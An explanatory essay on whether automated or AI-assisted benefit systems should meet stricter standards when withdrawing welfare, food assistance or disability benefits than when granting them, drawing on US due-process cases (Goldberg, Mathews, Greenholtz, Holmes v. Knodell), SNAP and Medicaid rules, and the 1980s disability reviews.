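# Should AI apply stricter standards when it takes a benefit away than when it grants one?

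## What it means to withdraw, grant or refuse a benefit

Public agencies use software to help decide who receives and who loses welfare payments, health cover, food assistance and similar benefits. Some of this software only compares records or applies rules officials wrote in advance, and some learns patterns from past cases. Lawyers, and more recently designers of AI systems, have asked whether taking away a benefit someone already has requires better evidence or more careful steps than refusing a first-time applicant.

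Suppose a warehouse worker with two children qualifies for $300 a month in food assistance. In one case, she applies in March and the office refuses her because a government database still lists a job she left in the autumn. In the other, she has been getting the $300 for two years, and the office stops it in March because of the same outdated entry. The evidence and the mistake are the same, and either way the family is $300 short in April. If the second mistake is worse, the office has a reason to be surer of its facts before stopping a payment than before refusing one. Otherwise, extra care for recipients may be little more than a reward for having applied earlier.

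### Four errors and who bears them

A grant gives a person a benefit they did not have, a refusal turns an applicant down, and a withdrawal takes away all or part of a benefit the person already has. An agency can wrongly grant, refuse or withdraw a benefit, or fail to withdraw one when it should.

| Error | What happens | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful grant | An applicant who does not qualify gets the benefit | The public budget, and the recipient too if the agency later wants the money back |
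| Wrongful refusal | An applicant who qualifies gets nothing | The applicant and the household |
| Wrongful withdrawal | A recipient who still qualifies loses some or all of the benefit | The recipient, the household and sometimes a landlord or other creditor |
| Wrongful continuation | A recipient who no longer qualifies keeps the benefit | The public budget, and the recipient too if the agency later wants the money back |

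Unless an agency gets better information, it can reduce one kind of error only by making more of another. If it demands more proof before withdrawing a benefit, it will make fewer wrongful withdrawals but more wrongful continuations. If it demands more proof from applicants, it will make fewer wrongful grants but more wrongful refusals. An applicant usually has to show that she qualifies, so doubt tends to end in refusal. Under a stricter standard for withdrawal, a recipient would keep her payment despite the same amount of doubt.

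Some wrongful refusals involve no judgement about eligibility. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) is a paper on access to SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. It discusses Holmes v. Knodell, a lawsuit over applicants who lost out because long waits and difficulty reaching a live member of staff kept them from getting an interview and completing the process. The paper calls this "emergent arbitrariness" because the harm came from the service as a whole, and no single rule in the software was plainly wrong. An agency that tested only the accuracy of its eligibility rules would have missed this harm.

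### Stopping, suspending, reducing and clawing back

An agency can stop a benefit permanently, suspend it while it investigates, reduce it, or recover money it has already paid. The rules for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, appear online in eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* (2026). They define an "action" as a termination, suspension or reduction, and include an increase in the premiums or charges a person must pay. Otherwise, an agency could leave a person's cover unchanged but charge more for it without taking an "action".

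A recipient's rent falls due on the same day whether the agency has ended a payment or only suspended it, though the agency may think of suspension as a mild, temporary step. Clawing back a benefit differs from the other actions because it applies to payments already made. The recipient has probably spent the money, so the agency creates a debt, and the person may have to find payslips from years ago to contest it.

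A single dispute can involve several of these forms. Under the SNAP rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a household that appeals within the notice period keeps its benefit at the old level, normally until the hearing decision. If the household loses, the state must raise a claim for everything it overpaid in the meantime. Medicaid agencies may also recover the cost of services they continued only because of the appeal. Because continued benefits may have to be repaid, a cautious family might decline them. To prevent households from doing so by accident, the SNAP rules require the state to assume that a household wants continued benefits unless it clearly waives them on the form.

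### Why renewal is a borderline case

Many benefits last for a fixed period and end unless they are renewed. When a renewal fails, one could describe the person as a recipient who lost a benefit or as an applicant who did not get a new one. SNAP tends toward one of these descriptions and Medicaid toward the other.

In SNAP, a household's right to keep benefits during an appeal ends when its certification period ends, even if the hearing is still pending. The household may then reapply. Medicaid agencies, by contrast, must keep covering eligible people until they are "found to be ineligible", according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Furnishing Medicaid* (2025). Another Medicaid regulation, on eCFR, uses the term "procedural disenrollment", which describes a termination, for ending someone's cover after advance notice for reasons unrelated to whether the person qualifies.

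A 2009 case illustrates the SNAP approach. In a *Fair Hearing Decision*, the Alaska Office of Hearings and Appeals recorded that a woman signed her renewal form on 5 July and the state agency stamped it as received on 13 July. Her food stamps, as SNAP benefits were then known, ran out on 31 July, but the agency did not finish its decision until 19 August. Her benefit ended automatically because the agency was late, although nobody had yet found her ineligible. Under current SNAP rules, if an eligible household files before the period ends and the agency's own fault delays the decision for more than 30 days, the state owes a full month's benefit for the first month of the new period, but the household can still go without while it waits.

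Judges had to classify renewals long before software was involved. *Fairness* (Allars, 1987) describes how English courts used to sort disputes into forfeiture cases, where someone lost a job, a membership or another legal right, and application cases, where someone asked for something they had no particular claim to. Courts usually required natural justice, roughly a fair chance to be heard, in forfeiture cases and usually did not in application cases. Later they added a class in between for people with a "legitimate expectation" that a right would continue or that an authority would renew it. In those cases the question was what had made the person unsuitable for something they had previously been thought suitable for. In the warehouse worker's case, the office would have to point to some change since it last approved her.

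Someone who had held a benefit before did not necessarily fall into the middle category. *Cowley v Heartley* (1986) approved an earlier ruling, *McInnes v Onslow-Fane*, in which the court treated a man who had once held a boxing licence, and had since been refused repeatedly, as an ordinary applicant.

The disagreement is about the baseline, the state of affairs against which a change counts as a loss or a gain. A failed renewal is a loss if April is compared with March, but a refusal if April is compared with what recipients were legally entitled to after 31 March, which was nothing. If recipients get careful treatment only in the middle of a period, an agency can avoid this by shortening the periods and letting more people drop off at the end of them.

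### Five ways a standard can be stricter

People who want a stricter standard for withdrawals may have quite different things in mind:

1. More evidence. The agency acts only when it is surer of its facts, for instance when two independent records agree.
2. A shifted burden of proof. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the facts stay unclear. An applicant who can't show when her job ended gets nothing, whereas a recipient with the same gap in her papers would keep her payment unless the office could show that she still has the job.
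3. Ask first instead of suspend first. The agency keeps paying while the person has time to answer, and does not stop the money before requesting an explanation.
4. A human decision-maker. Software may flag a case, but an official has to decide it.
5. Easier reversal. The withdrawal goes ahead in the ordinary way, but the person can undo it quickly and recover what they missed.

An agency can adopt any of these without the others. Medicaid generally gives people a chance to object before the agency acts. The agency sends notice at least 10 days ahead, and if the person requests a hearing before the date of the action, services normally continue until the decision. The SNAP notice rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also requires at least 10 days' notice. Neither notice period, by itself, requires the agency to have stronger evidence. Medicaid's exception for probable fraud allows less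 notice but requires more evidence. The agency may cut the notice to five days, but it must have facts that point to fraud and must verify them through secondary sources if possible.

Refused Medicaid applicants can have a hearing, just as recipients can. The recipient's advantage is having a service to keep while waiting for the hearing.

Putting a person in charge also doesn't mean that anyone asks the claimant. News Sniffer's archived report, *DWP program that automatically approves landlord benefit deduction requests ruled unlawful*, concerns the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which can pay part of a tenant's benefit to a landlord who says the tenant owes money. Officials handled the requests, and the department had no explicit policy of leaving claimants out. But lawyers for Roberts, a claimant who disputed the debt, said a computer program directed officials to approve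 the requests automatically. Officials rejected his appeal after three months, then reversed their decision within days of learning that he was going to court.

A rule can also make a withdrawal easier to reverse without adding other protections. If a Medicaid agency cuts or stops services without the required advance notice, it must generally restore them for a person who asks for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the notice it did send. A SNAP household that misses the appeal deadline can get its old benefit back by showing good cause for the delay. Both rules help after the money or coverage has gone, so they are less useful to a family without savings.

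### Reasons for and against an asymmetry

People who favor a stricter standard for withdrawals argue that a loss hurts more than a missed gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. They add that recipients have made plans around the money, such as signing a lease, and that the agency has already found them eligible once, which is evidence that they qualify. Finally, they argue that the state acts against someone when it withdraws a benefit but only declines to act when it refuses one.

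However, applicants may be needier than recipients, because they have been living without the benefit. Stronger protection for recipients also favours whoever received the benefit first. When an agency hesitates to withdraw a benefit, it spends public money on people who no longer qualify.

These reasons call for different kinds of strictness. Someone with a lease needs time, which is mostly a reason to ask before taking the benefit away. The earlier finding of eligibility bears more on the evidence required and the burden of proof.

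Some law already distinguishes between withdrawing a benefit and refusing one. In 1972 a New York court, in *Sumpter v. White Plains Housing Authority*, noted that the state could not revoke a liquor licence without a formal hearing, but that a rejected applicant had no right to a hearing. It added that prisoners had a right to counsel when the authorities sought to revoke their parole, but not when they first asked for it.

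### Data matching, fixed rules and machine learning

Data matching compares two sets of records to find people whose details differ. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the DWP uses it to highlight discrepancies between its own data and that of other agencies. A discrepancy doesn't show which record is right. The warehouse worker's old job would show up as one, and someone would still have to find out that she had left. Problems arise when an agency acts on the discrepancy without checking. *Due Process on Hold* mentions a US case in which an automated match in effect added an eligibility requirement that federal law did not contain. The remedy in that case was simply to remove the match.

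Fixed-rule automation applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as an income limit or an expiry date. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development told RNZ (2025) that its automated process for regranting benefits runs "a series of simple checks" against the legal requirements. A faulty rule is wrong in the same way for everyone it covers, so the fault is easier to trace but can affect a great many people. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients without using machine learning.

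In machine learning, nobody writes out the full rule. Zajko explains in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* that the algorithm changes as it receives feedback on its performance, and that new data can update it. Counsel reports that since around 2022 the DWP has used a model trained on past fraud to score new claims for advance payments, and that staff review the claims that score above a threshold. The DWP therefore uses the model when deciding whether to grant money, before any question of withdrawal arises.

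The newest variety uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, a language model checks it against the documents and the state's written instructions, and a person reviews whatever the model flags before payment goes out. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags point to real errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see. Out of 100 flags, 64 lead to a correction, 16 point to real errors that go uncorrected, and 20 are false alarms. The first 80% figure, which is assumed rather than measured, is a form of precision. In benefit checks, precision usually means the share of flagged cases that are actually ineligible. Because a flag in this system only sends the file to a reviewer, the 20 false alarms waste some staff time. If a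 flag suspended payment instead, they would leave 20 households without money.

The same goes for predictions about people. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) describes tools that estimate a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment. Australia's tool used logistic regression, a conventional statistical method, while Flanders used machine learning on very large data sets. A study of the Flemish tool found that it was 2.6 times more likely to wrongly class jobseekers born abroad as high risk. A high-risk label can lead to an offer of voluntary training, or to compulsory duties that a person can lose their payment for not meeting. An error rate that an agency could tolerate when offering training might be unacceptable when it imposes duties.

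The EU AI Act does not set a stricter standard for AI used to withdraw a benefit than for AI used to grant or refuse one. It classes as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. Examples from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk include a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit and one that flags suspicious applications for an official to examine, since a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A tool that only matches people with support services and fills in the application for them falls outside this category, so the Act regulates it more lightly. The Act applies in part today and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline.

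## Goldberg v. Kelly and the hearing before benefits stop

Unlike the EU AI Act, American constitutional law gives extra protection to people who already have a benefit. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how that rule applied to people on welfare in New York City. Caseworkers there made the decisions to end benefits by hand, but lawyers have since used the same principles to challenge withdrawals made by computer.

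### What the Court decided in 1970

Twenty people who had lost, or were about to lose, welfare payments brought the suits. For fourteen of them, the payments came from Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a federally supported programme for poor families. For the other six, they came from Home Relief, which New York funded without federal help. Juan DeJesus lost his Home Relief for refusing counselling for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, without deciding whether he was right. Angela Velez, a single parent with four children, could not pay her rent and lost her home, according to Hearing Voices' *Your Constitutional Rights!*.

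When the plaintiffs sued, officials could stop a payment without warning. The city then adopted a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss those doubts with the recipient first. If a supervisor agreed that the person no longer qualified, the city sent a letter explaining why. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and to add a written statement. If that official sided with the caseworker, the money stopped at once. The recipient could have a "fair hearing" only after the payments stopped. An independent state officer ran the hearing, which allowed witnesses and cross-examination, and recipients who won received back pay. State rules called for the hearing within ten working days, but agencies did not keep to that limit.

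By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the city already let recipients respond in writing before it stopped their benefits, and it offered a full hearing afterward. The Court held that this was not enough. Before payments stopped, a recipient had to be able to appear in person, argue aloud, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she could find one. The official in charge had to be impartial, rely only on the evidence at the hearing and give reasons. Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, thought written statements were unrealistic for people with little schooling and no professional help. He also thought the caseworker could not safely speak for the recipient, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against her. But the Court did not require a full trial or a lawyer at public expense, and it left the seven days' notice in place. It also did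 not raise the amount of evidence an agency needed, so an official who held a proper hearing could still stop a payment on the same facts as before.

Brennan's main reason for requiring a hearing first was that a recipient whose benefits are wrongly stopped loses "the very means by which to live while he waits". A government contractor or a dismissed official may suffer badly from a mistake, but most have something to fall back on until someone corrects it. A person looking for food also has less time for the paperwork needed to fight the case. The Court accepted that the state would keep paying some ineligible people in the meantime and would probably never get the money back.

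This is a strong argument for speed and care, but it does not by itself favour recipients over applicants. An eligible applicant with no money has nothing to live on while she waits either. If anything separated the plaintiffs from her, it was the Court's premise that welfare is an entitlement for people who qualify, and she qualifies too. In explaining why a withdrawal needed due process, the Court also relied on cases about refusals. Two of the precedents that Brennan cited for treating welfare as more than a privilege concerned a worker disqualified from unemployment compensation and taxpayers denied an exemption.

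### Black's prediction

Three justices dissented. Hugo Black noted that more than nine million people nationally were on welfare, and supposed that officials in a hurry to relieve suffering had put many of them on the rolls by mistake. He objected that the government would now have to keep paying people it had never owed anything. He knew of no other situation in which the law made an alleged debtor keep paying a penniless claimant, without security, while they disputed whether the debt existed.

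He predicted that if judges weighed a recipient's survival against the cost to the government, the recipient would win every time. The next plaintiffs would demand a full court review before any cutoff, and then a free lawyer. Agencies that needed years to undo a decision would protect themselves by making "an exhaustive investigation" before they admitted anyone. Many needy people would never get onto the rolls, or would stay destitute while officials investigated them.

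Black was warning that requiring a hearing before benefits stop would lead to more wrongful continuations, and also to longer waits and more wrongful refusals for applicants. If he was right, a rule meant to protect poor people would protect some of them while harming others who might be poorer.

Part of Black's forecast soon proved wrong. The Court did not require judicial review before a cutoff, and six years later it refused to extend even the *Goldberg* hearing to disability payments. His prediction about admissions is harder to judge because he described an incentive but gave no figures. The incentive is real, since anyone who finds a decision hard to reverse has reason to hesitate over it. But it leads to long investigations only where the agency can take its time. Under the food assistance rules, a state must provide benefits to eligible applicants within 30 days, and within seven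 days to some applicants with very low incomes. These deadlines limit how long an office can investigate, but the office can still demand more documents.

### Why disability payments could stop sooner

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability payments in 1968 because of chronic anxiety and a strained back. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he had not improved. The agency read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it believed his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. His payments were to end after July. He could have had a full hearing later, but he wanted one before the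 payments stopped, as the welfare recipients had.

He lost. Writing for the majority, Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three things for a court to consider:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would use up.

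Powell gave no formula, but his factors roughly mean that a safeguard is worth having if the reduction in the risk of error, multiplied by the harm of each error, exceeds the safeguard's cost. Suppose a hearing would cut wrongful withdrawals from 6 in 100 cases to 2 in 100, and each wrongful withdrawal does $5,000 of harm. The hearing would then prevent an average of $200 of harm per case, so it would be worth holding if it cost $150 per case but not if it cost $300. That cost includes payments to ineligible people while they wait for their hearing.

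Powell thought disability payments differed from welfare on each factor. The government pays disability insurance to workers regardless of their wealth, so a person who loses it may have savings, a working spouse or another pension, and can turn to welfare or food stamps if those run out. The evidence is mostly medical, and doctors can put their findings in writing more easily than a welfare recipient can defend her honesty by letter. Eldridge's side could also see the file. Continuing full payment until a hearing was over would be expensive because nearly everyone would ask for one, and money spent on people who didn't qualify might leave less for people who did.

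The argument about need is the weakest of these. Powell conceded that a disabled worker can hardly take a temporary job while waiting, and that the wait between the cutoff and a decision after a hearing was more than a year. Brennan, dissenting with Justice Thurgood Marshall, reported that in that time Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children slept in one bed.

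The Court also had trouble establishing how often the agency was wrong. The parties offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%. The lowest was an overall rate, which in effect counts everyone who never appealed as correctly cut off, including people too ill or discouraged to try. The highest covered only decisions that people had appealed after asking the agency to reconsider, which leaves out most of the easy cases. Recipients could also submit new evidence at any stage, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases included a new medical examination, so a reversal did not always mean that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available. Powell reasonably treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, though his analysis of the risk-of-error factor then rested largely on his view of doctors' reports.

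In *Mathews*, Eldridge received a letter, reasons and a chance to reply before his payments ended, so the Court did not approve stopping payments without asking the recipient. He did not get an in-person hearing before they ended, and the law at that time also left him with the continuing burden of proving that he was disabled. Congress changed this in 1984 by requiring evidence of medical improvement.

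### Losing a freedom and not getting one

Parole allows a comparison between recipients and applicants that neither case made, because a board can refuse to release a prisoner or send a released prisoner back, and conditional freedom is at stake both times. The U.S. Supreme Court had already required a hearing before a board revoked parole when it considered *Greenholtz v. Nebraska Penal Inmates* (1979). The Nebraska board had refused to release the prisoners in that case, who argued that they deserved the same protection because the same freedom was at stake.

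Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, rejected the comparison. He quoted Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, who had written in 1975 of the "human difference between losing what one has and not getting what one wants". A parolee may have a job, live with his family and have formed ties that a return to prison would break, while a prisoner seeking parole only hopes for release. Burger also cited an earlier ruling that gave more weight to a parolee's reliance on staying free than to a prisoner's anticipation of release, so the distinction rested on plans and attachments as well as feelings.

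Two separate opinions in the same U.S. Supreme Court case disputed this. Powell doubted that the difference was as large as Burger implied, because parole is the first relief from prison life and prisoners often shape years of behaviour around the earliest date they might get it. Marshall, joined by Brennan and Justice John Paul Stevens, accepted that there was "obviously some difference" but denied that it affected whether a prisoner had a protected interest. The Court had earlier protected prisoners against losing credits for good behaviour, which shorten a sentence, even though a prisoner who loses them loses only freedom he expected to have later.

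Marshall's argument that the prisoners should have had some protection is the stronger one, but he does not show that they should have had as much as parolees. If two men want the same freedom and one would also lose a job and a home by being denied it, he has more to lose, and that seems a fair reason to take more care. But reliance is not limited to people who already receive a benefit. The warehouse worker who applies for food assistance in March may have signed her lease when she still had wages. Refusing her puts that lease at risk just as surely as stopping the payments of a neighbour who signed while on benefits.

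Burger also argued that the two decisions involve different kinds of questions. Revocation begins with whether the parolee broke the conditions of parole. Release depends largely on a forecast of how the prisoner will behave, along with judgements about deterrence and respect for the law. A formal hearing is less obviously good at predicting what someone will do than at establishing what he has done, so requiring one for release decisions would add cost without removing many errors.

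Marshall replied that the two decisions were not so different, because a board that finds a violation still has to predict whether the parolee should be sent back. Predictions about release also rest on facts in a file, and the files contained mistakes. The Nebraska board told one prisoner to enrol in a self-improvement programme when he was already in every programme the prison offered. A prisoner in another case was refused parole because his file wrongly recorded that he had used a gun in a robbery. Either man could have corrected the record if he had known what was in it. This suggests that a prisoner should see the main facts behind a refusal, which is roughly what Marshall wanted and doesn't require a trial.

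The argument from prediction gives little support to an asymmetry in welfare, whatever its merits for parole. An office asks the same questions about income and household size when it admits someone as when it removes her. Whether the warehouse worker left her job in the autumn is a question about the past in both cases. Predictive software doesn't fit Burger's distinction either, because an office that stops payments over a high fraud score is using a prediction to withdraw a benefit. By Burger's reasoning, the better response is to establish the facts first.

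The majority then weakened its own distinction by accepting that a statute can protect someone who has never held the benefit in question. Nebraska law provided that the board "shall" release an eligible prisoner unless it found one of four reasons not to, and Burger agreed that this wording created an expectation with some constitutional protection. He still found the existing procedure sufficient, because prisoners got at least one review a year, a chance to speak and reasons for a refusal.

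### How far applicants are protected

Burger took his test from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth had a one-year contract to teach at a Wisconsin state university. The university did not rehire him when the contract ran out, and the Court held that it owed him no hearing. To have property in a benefit, a person needs "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it", not just a need or a hope, and Roth's claim had ended with his contract. SNAP treats a household in much the same way once its certification period has run out.

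With public benefits, a claim of that kind comes from the statute. If officials must pay everyone who meets certain conditions, an eligible applicant would seem to have as good a claim as a recipient, although *Roth* also describes protected property as something a person has already acquired. If officials can choose whom to pay, even a recipient may have no claim to next month's money. A legislature can also decline to make a benefit an entitlement. When Congress replaced AFDC in 1996, it wrote that the new federal programme entitled no individual to assistance, though a state's own law may still create an entitlement.

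In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), Florida farmers said they missed the deadline to apply for emergency loans because the government had failed to publicise the programme properly. The Supreme Court remarked that it had never held that applicants, as distinct from people already receiving benefits, have a protected claim. It did not decide whether they do, because it found that the government had given enough notice anyway.

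Lower courts have gone further. In *Kapps v. Wing* (2005), the federal appeals court for New York held that applicants who met the fixed conditions of a heating aid programme for poor households had a property interest in the aid. It also held that the agency had to explain its decisions well enough for people to challenge them. On this view, the Constitution protects eligible applicants too, and *Mathews* determines how much procedure they get. They may well get less than recipients, but a court would have to justify the difference by weighing need, risk and cost.

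Missouri's food assistance programme, SNAP, shows how much applicants can suffer without anyone deciding that they are ineligible. In *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri described the state's interview process. Applicants had to speak to staff, usually by telephone, within 30 days. In July 2023, the average caller waited more than fifty minutes, and the system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line before they reached the queue.

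The software followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning. When a queue was over its limit, the telephone system added two hours to the estimated wait. If that ran past closing time, it played a recorded message and hung up. At 2 p.m., for example, it hung up on callers if the estimated wait was just over two hours, although the centre stayed open until six. The system also rang applicants, but usually only once. Someone who answered at work and pressed the key for "no time now" never got another automatic call. After 30 days a separate program denied every application that had not had an interview, whether or not the person had tried to get one. In 2023 it denied almost 60,000 applications, including renewals.

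The 30-day limit is meant to make the state act quickly, but Missouri had used it as a reason to deny applications. Black had predicted that exhaustive investigation would cause delays. Missouri's delays came from too few staff, but their effect on applicants was much the same. Judge Harpool wrote that the denials were based "on the inadequacies of [the Department of Social Services'] process" and not on eligibility, as quoted by Kansas City's public radio station, KCUR (2024).

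It is less clear that the 2024 ruling gave applicants a constitutional victory. *Due Process on Hold* reads it as finding that a call centre had violated procedural due process, perhaps the first ruling of its kind. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe it more narrowly. According to NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), the judgment rested on the food assistance statute and the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the court brought in due process a year later, in its relief order. The statute requires "timely, accurate, and fair service to applicants for, and participants in" the programme. Because it names both groups, the court could use it to protect applicants without answering the question left open in *Lyng*.

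The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri issued that relief order, *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), after a year in which the state had made little progress. The judge said people "have gone hungry", according to KCUR's *Missouri is still illegally denying food assistance despite court order* (2025). The state had 60 days to stop denying people who had made reasonable attempts to be interviewed, and to cut such denials to no more than 20% of all applications. It also had to cut average waits to 20 minutes or less for 90% of callers. In September 2025, a missed interview was still the only reason for 37% of denials, according to NCLEJ. By November, the state was asking an appeals court to overturn both rulings.

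Even if Missouri fully complies, an applicant will get a fairer chance to be interviewed but no food money until the state approves her. A court can order an agency to keep paying a recipient until their dispute is resolved. Paying an applicant during a dispute would mean granting the benefit before anyone had found her eligible.

### When the legislature cuts everyone's benefit

A recipient is entitled to a benefit only as long as the law provides for it. In 1981 Congress reduced the share of earnings that households could exclude when calculating their food stamps, from 20% to 18%, which lowered or ended benefits for many working families. Massachusetts sent a general notice to more than 16,000 households without telling each one its new amount. Recipients sued, and in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that Congress had changed the entitlement itself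 and that the legislative process was all the process they were due.

The reasoning follows from the purpose of a hearing, which is to settle disputed facts. DeJesus could have used one to show that he did not take drugs, but no household in Massachusetts could have shown that the figure was still 20%. Brennan had left room for this result in *Goldberg*, where he expressly did not decide whether a recipient needs to argue in person when nobody disputes the facts.

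A household might still dispute its own case, for instance if a clerk or a program had entered the wrong wage. *Atkins* does not excuse mistakes in applying a new rule to a particular family. It also does not protect an agency whose software imposes a condition that the legislature never passed, even if the software affects as many people as an Act of Congress.

### What the ruling became in practice

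*Goldberg* might have left agencies holding two hearings in each disputed case, a short one before the cutoff and a full one later. Brennan wrote in a footnote that a state would not need the earlier hearing if it kept paying until the full one was over. Before the ruling, federal officials had already published a regulation, due to take effect in July 1970, that would continue AFDC payments until the final decision after a hearing. By 1975, Powell noted, federal rules for this group of welfare programmes included every element of the *Goldberg* hearing.

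Medicaid still works this way, and its regulations explicitly require hearings to meet the *Goldberg* standard. The ten-day notice rule is 42 CFR 431.211, and the rule continuing services during an appeal is 42 CFR 431.230. Suppose the agency writes to a woman on 1 April that her cover will end on 11 April. If she asks for a hearing on 10 April, she stays covered until the decision. If she asks on 12 April, the agency may restore her cover but generally doesn't have to. The rules also reflect *Atkins*. If the hearing establishes that the only issue is one of law or policy, the agency can end her services before the decision, as long as it promptly tells her in writing.

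The 1970 ruling therefore now mostly gives recipients a right to notice and a chance to request a hearing before their benefits stop. An agency can automate nearly all of this process, including the letter, the ten-day countdown and the cutoff, so that no official looks at the case unless the recipient objects. Even the New York procedure that the Court struck down required a caseworker to talk to the recipient before the letter went out. Under the Medicaid rules, a recipient who never opens the letter can lose her coverage on the date printed in it without having spoken to anyone.

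## Two statutes that make withdrawal harder: US disability reviews and German social law

George Eldridge lost in *Mathews v. Eldridge* because the Court thought a written exchange was enough before disability payments stopped. Eight years later, Congress protected people in his position in a different way, by changing the facts that the Social Security Administration (SSA) must establish before it can end a disability benefit. German law places comparable restrictions on withdrawing many social benefits, and it also limits how long an agency has to correct its own mistakes.

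### The disability reviews of 1981 to 1984

In the 1970s SSA reviewed about 150,000 disability cases a year, mostly of people it had expected to recover or who showed signs of working. In 1980 Congress ordered a review at least every three years for everyone whose disability was not permanent, starting in January 1982, but SSA began in March 1981. *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984*, by Collins and Erfle, attributes the early start partly to a draft report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The report estimated that as many as one in five workers on the rolls might be ineligible, at a cost of $2 billion a year.

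SSA used a profile only to choose which cases to review. The profile described people SSA thought least likely to be disabled, based on details such as their age and how much they had received. A physician and an examiner at a state agency then decided each case, usually without meeting the person.

*Social Security* (Koitz, 1982), a briefing for Congress with figures running into 1984, reports that 1,297,000 people had been reviewed by December 1983. State agencies initially decided to end benefits for 476,000 of them, or 37%. People who appealed far enough got an in-person hearing before an administrative law judge. Between February 1982 and September 1983, these judges heard 152,000 appeals and reversed the termination in 92,000.

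As in Eldridge's case, the appeal figures leave out everyone who gave up. GAO later avoided this problem by checking the records of all 315,910 people who lost benefits between 1981 and 1984. By June 1987, 199,079 of them (63%) had won their benefits back, according to Common Dreams' *Social Security Cuts From Reagan Years Being Restored* (1989), and 21,176 had died. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (1989) reported that 58% of those still off the rolls had returned to work. The reviews therefore did find people who could work, but those people were at most about a fifth of everyone who lost benefits.

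The 63% also combines people whom SSA had misjudged under its own rules with people who got their benefits back because courts, and then Congress, changed the test. It therefore doesn't measure SSA's errors alone.

Getting benefits back could take a long time. Bennie Roten, a former meat cutter with a joint disease and a ruptured disk, waited a year and spent his life's savings in that time. Early in 1985 SSA was preparing to send at least 100,000 certified letters telling people that they could reapply, but many had moved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social Security’s Plan to Restore Lost Benefits Snarled in Red Tape*. People the agency couldn't find might not learn that they could reapply.

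### Why the reviews went wrong

From 1969 to 1976, SSA had tested for medical improvement when it reviewed recipients. It then dropped the test, and examiners began asking only whether the person could work now. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, later noted that SSA had used the same standard to remove recipients as to admit applicants. The reviews are therefore a large-scale example of what can happen when the two standards are the same.

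Gregory Ahart of GAO told a Senate subcommittee in 1982 that people with severe conditions and little or no improvement were losing benefits mainly because examiners treated each file as a new claim and gave no weight to the earlier finding of disability. Many recipients had qualified years earlier under looser criteria and now had to qualify again under stricter ones.

But a test of improvement would not have fixed every problem. State agencies often decided cases on thin medical evidence. GAO also found that in mental illness cases, SSA's guidance led examiners almost to presume that anyone who did not meet the listed criteria could do unskilled work. That presumption harmed applicants just as much, and they had no earlier award to protect them. Congress dealt with it separately in 1984 by pausing most reviews of people with mental impairments and ordering new criteria for recipients and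 applicants.

Federal law also worked against claimants by requiring more checks on approvals than on denials. The 1980 amendments required SSA to check a rising share of state agencies' favourable decisions, eventually 65%, before benefits were paid, but did not require it to check unfavourable ones. A state examiner was therefore more likely to hear about a wrongful approval than a wrongful denial. In June 1983, Margaret Heckler, the cabinet secretary responsible for SSA, proposed removing this bias.

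Congress first tried a procedural remedy, a law signed in January 1983 that temporarily let recipients keep their payments until an administrative law judge had decided their appeal. This mattered because reversals often took up to two years, according to *Trujillo v. Heckler* (1983), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. But examiners kept applying the same test, so people who had not improved still got termination letters. By May 1984 about 30 states had stopped terminating benefits or had adopted gentler procedures, some by choice and some under court order. Both houses then passed the Reform Act unanimously, and President Reagan signed it on 9 October 1984.

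### What SSA has to show now

An applicant for US disability benefits must prove that she is disabled, but under 42 U.S.C. 423(f), the Social Security Administration (SSA) can generally end a recipient's benefit only if there is substantial evidence that her condition has improved in a way that affects her ability to work, and that she can now do "substantial gainful activity". In 1984, SSA generally treated earnings of more than $300 a month as a sign of such activity.

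Examiners measure improvement from the most recent decision in the recipient's favour. The Social Security Administration's staff manual (2023) defines improvement as any decrease in the medical severity of the conditions she had then. The decrease must appear in symptoms, clinical signs or laboratory findings, and examiners disregard minor changes.

Congress also considered a 1983 House bill that would have required "clear and convincing evidence" before SSA could end a benefit. The final Act required only substantial evidence, roughly what a reasonable person would accept as enough, but changed what the evidence has to prove. Even if SSA has excellent evidence that a man can work today, it may have to keep paying him if he was just as able to work when it approved him.

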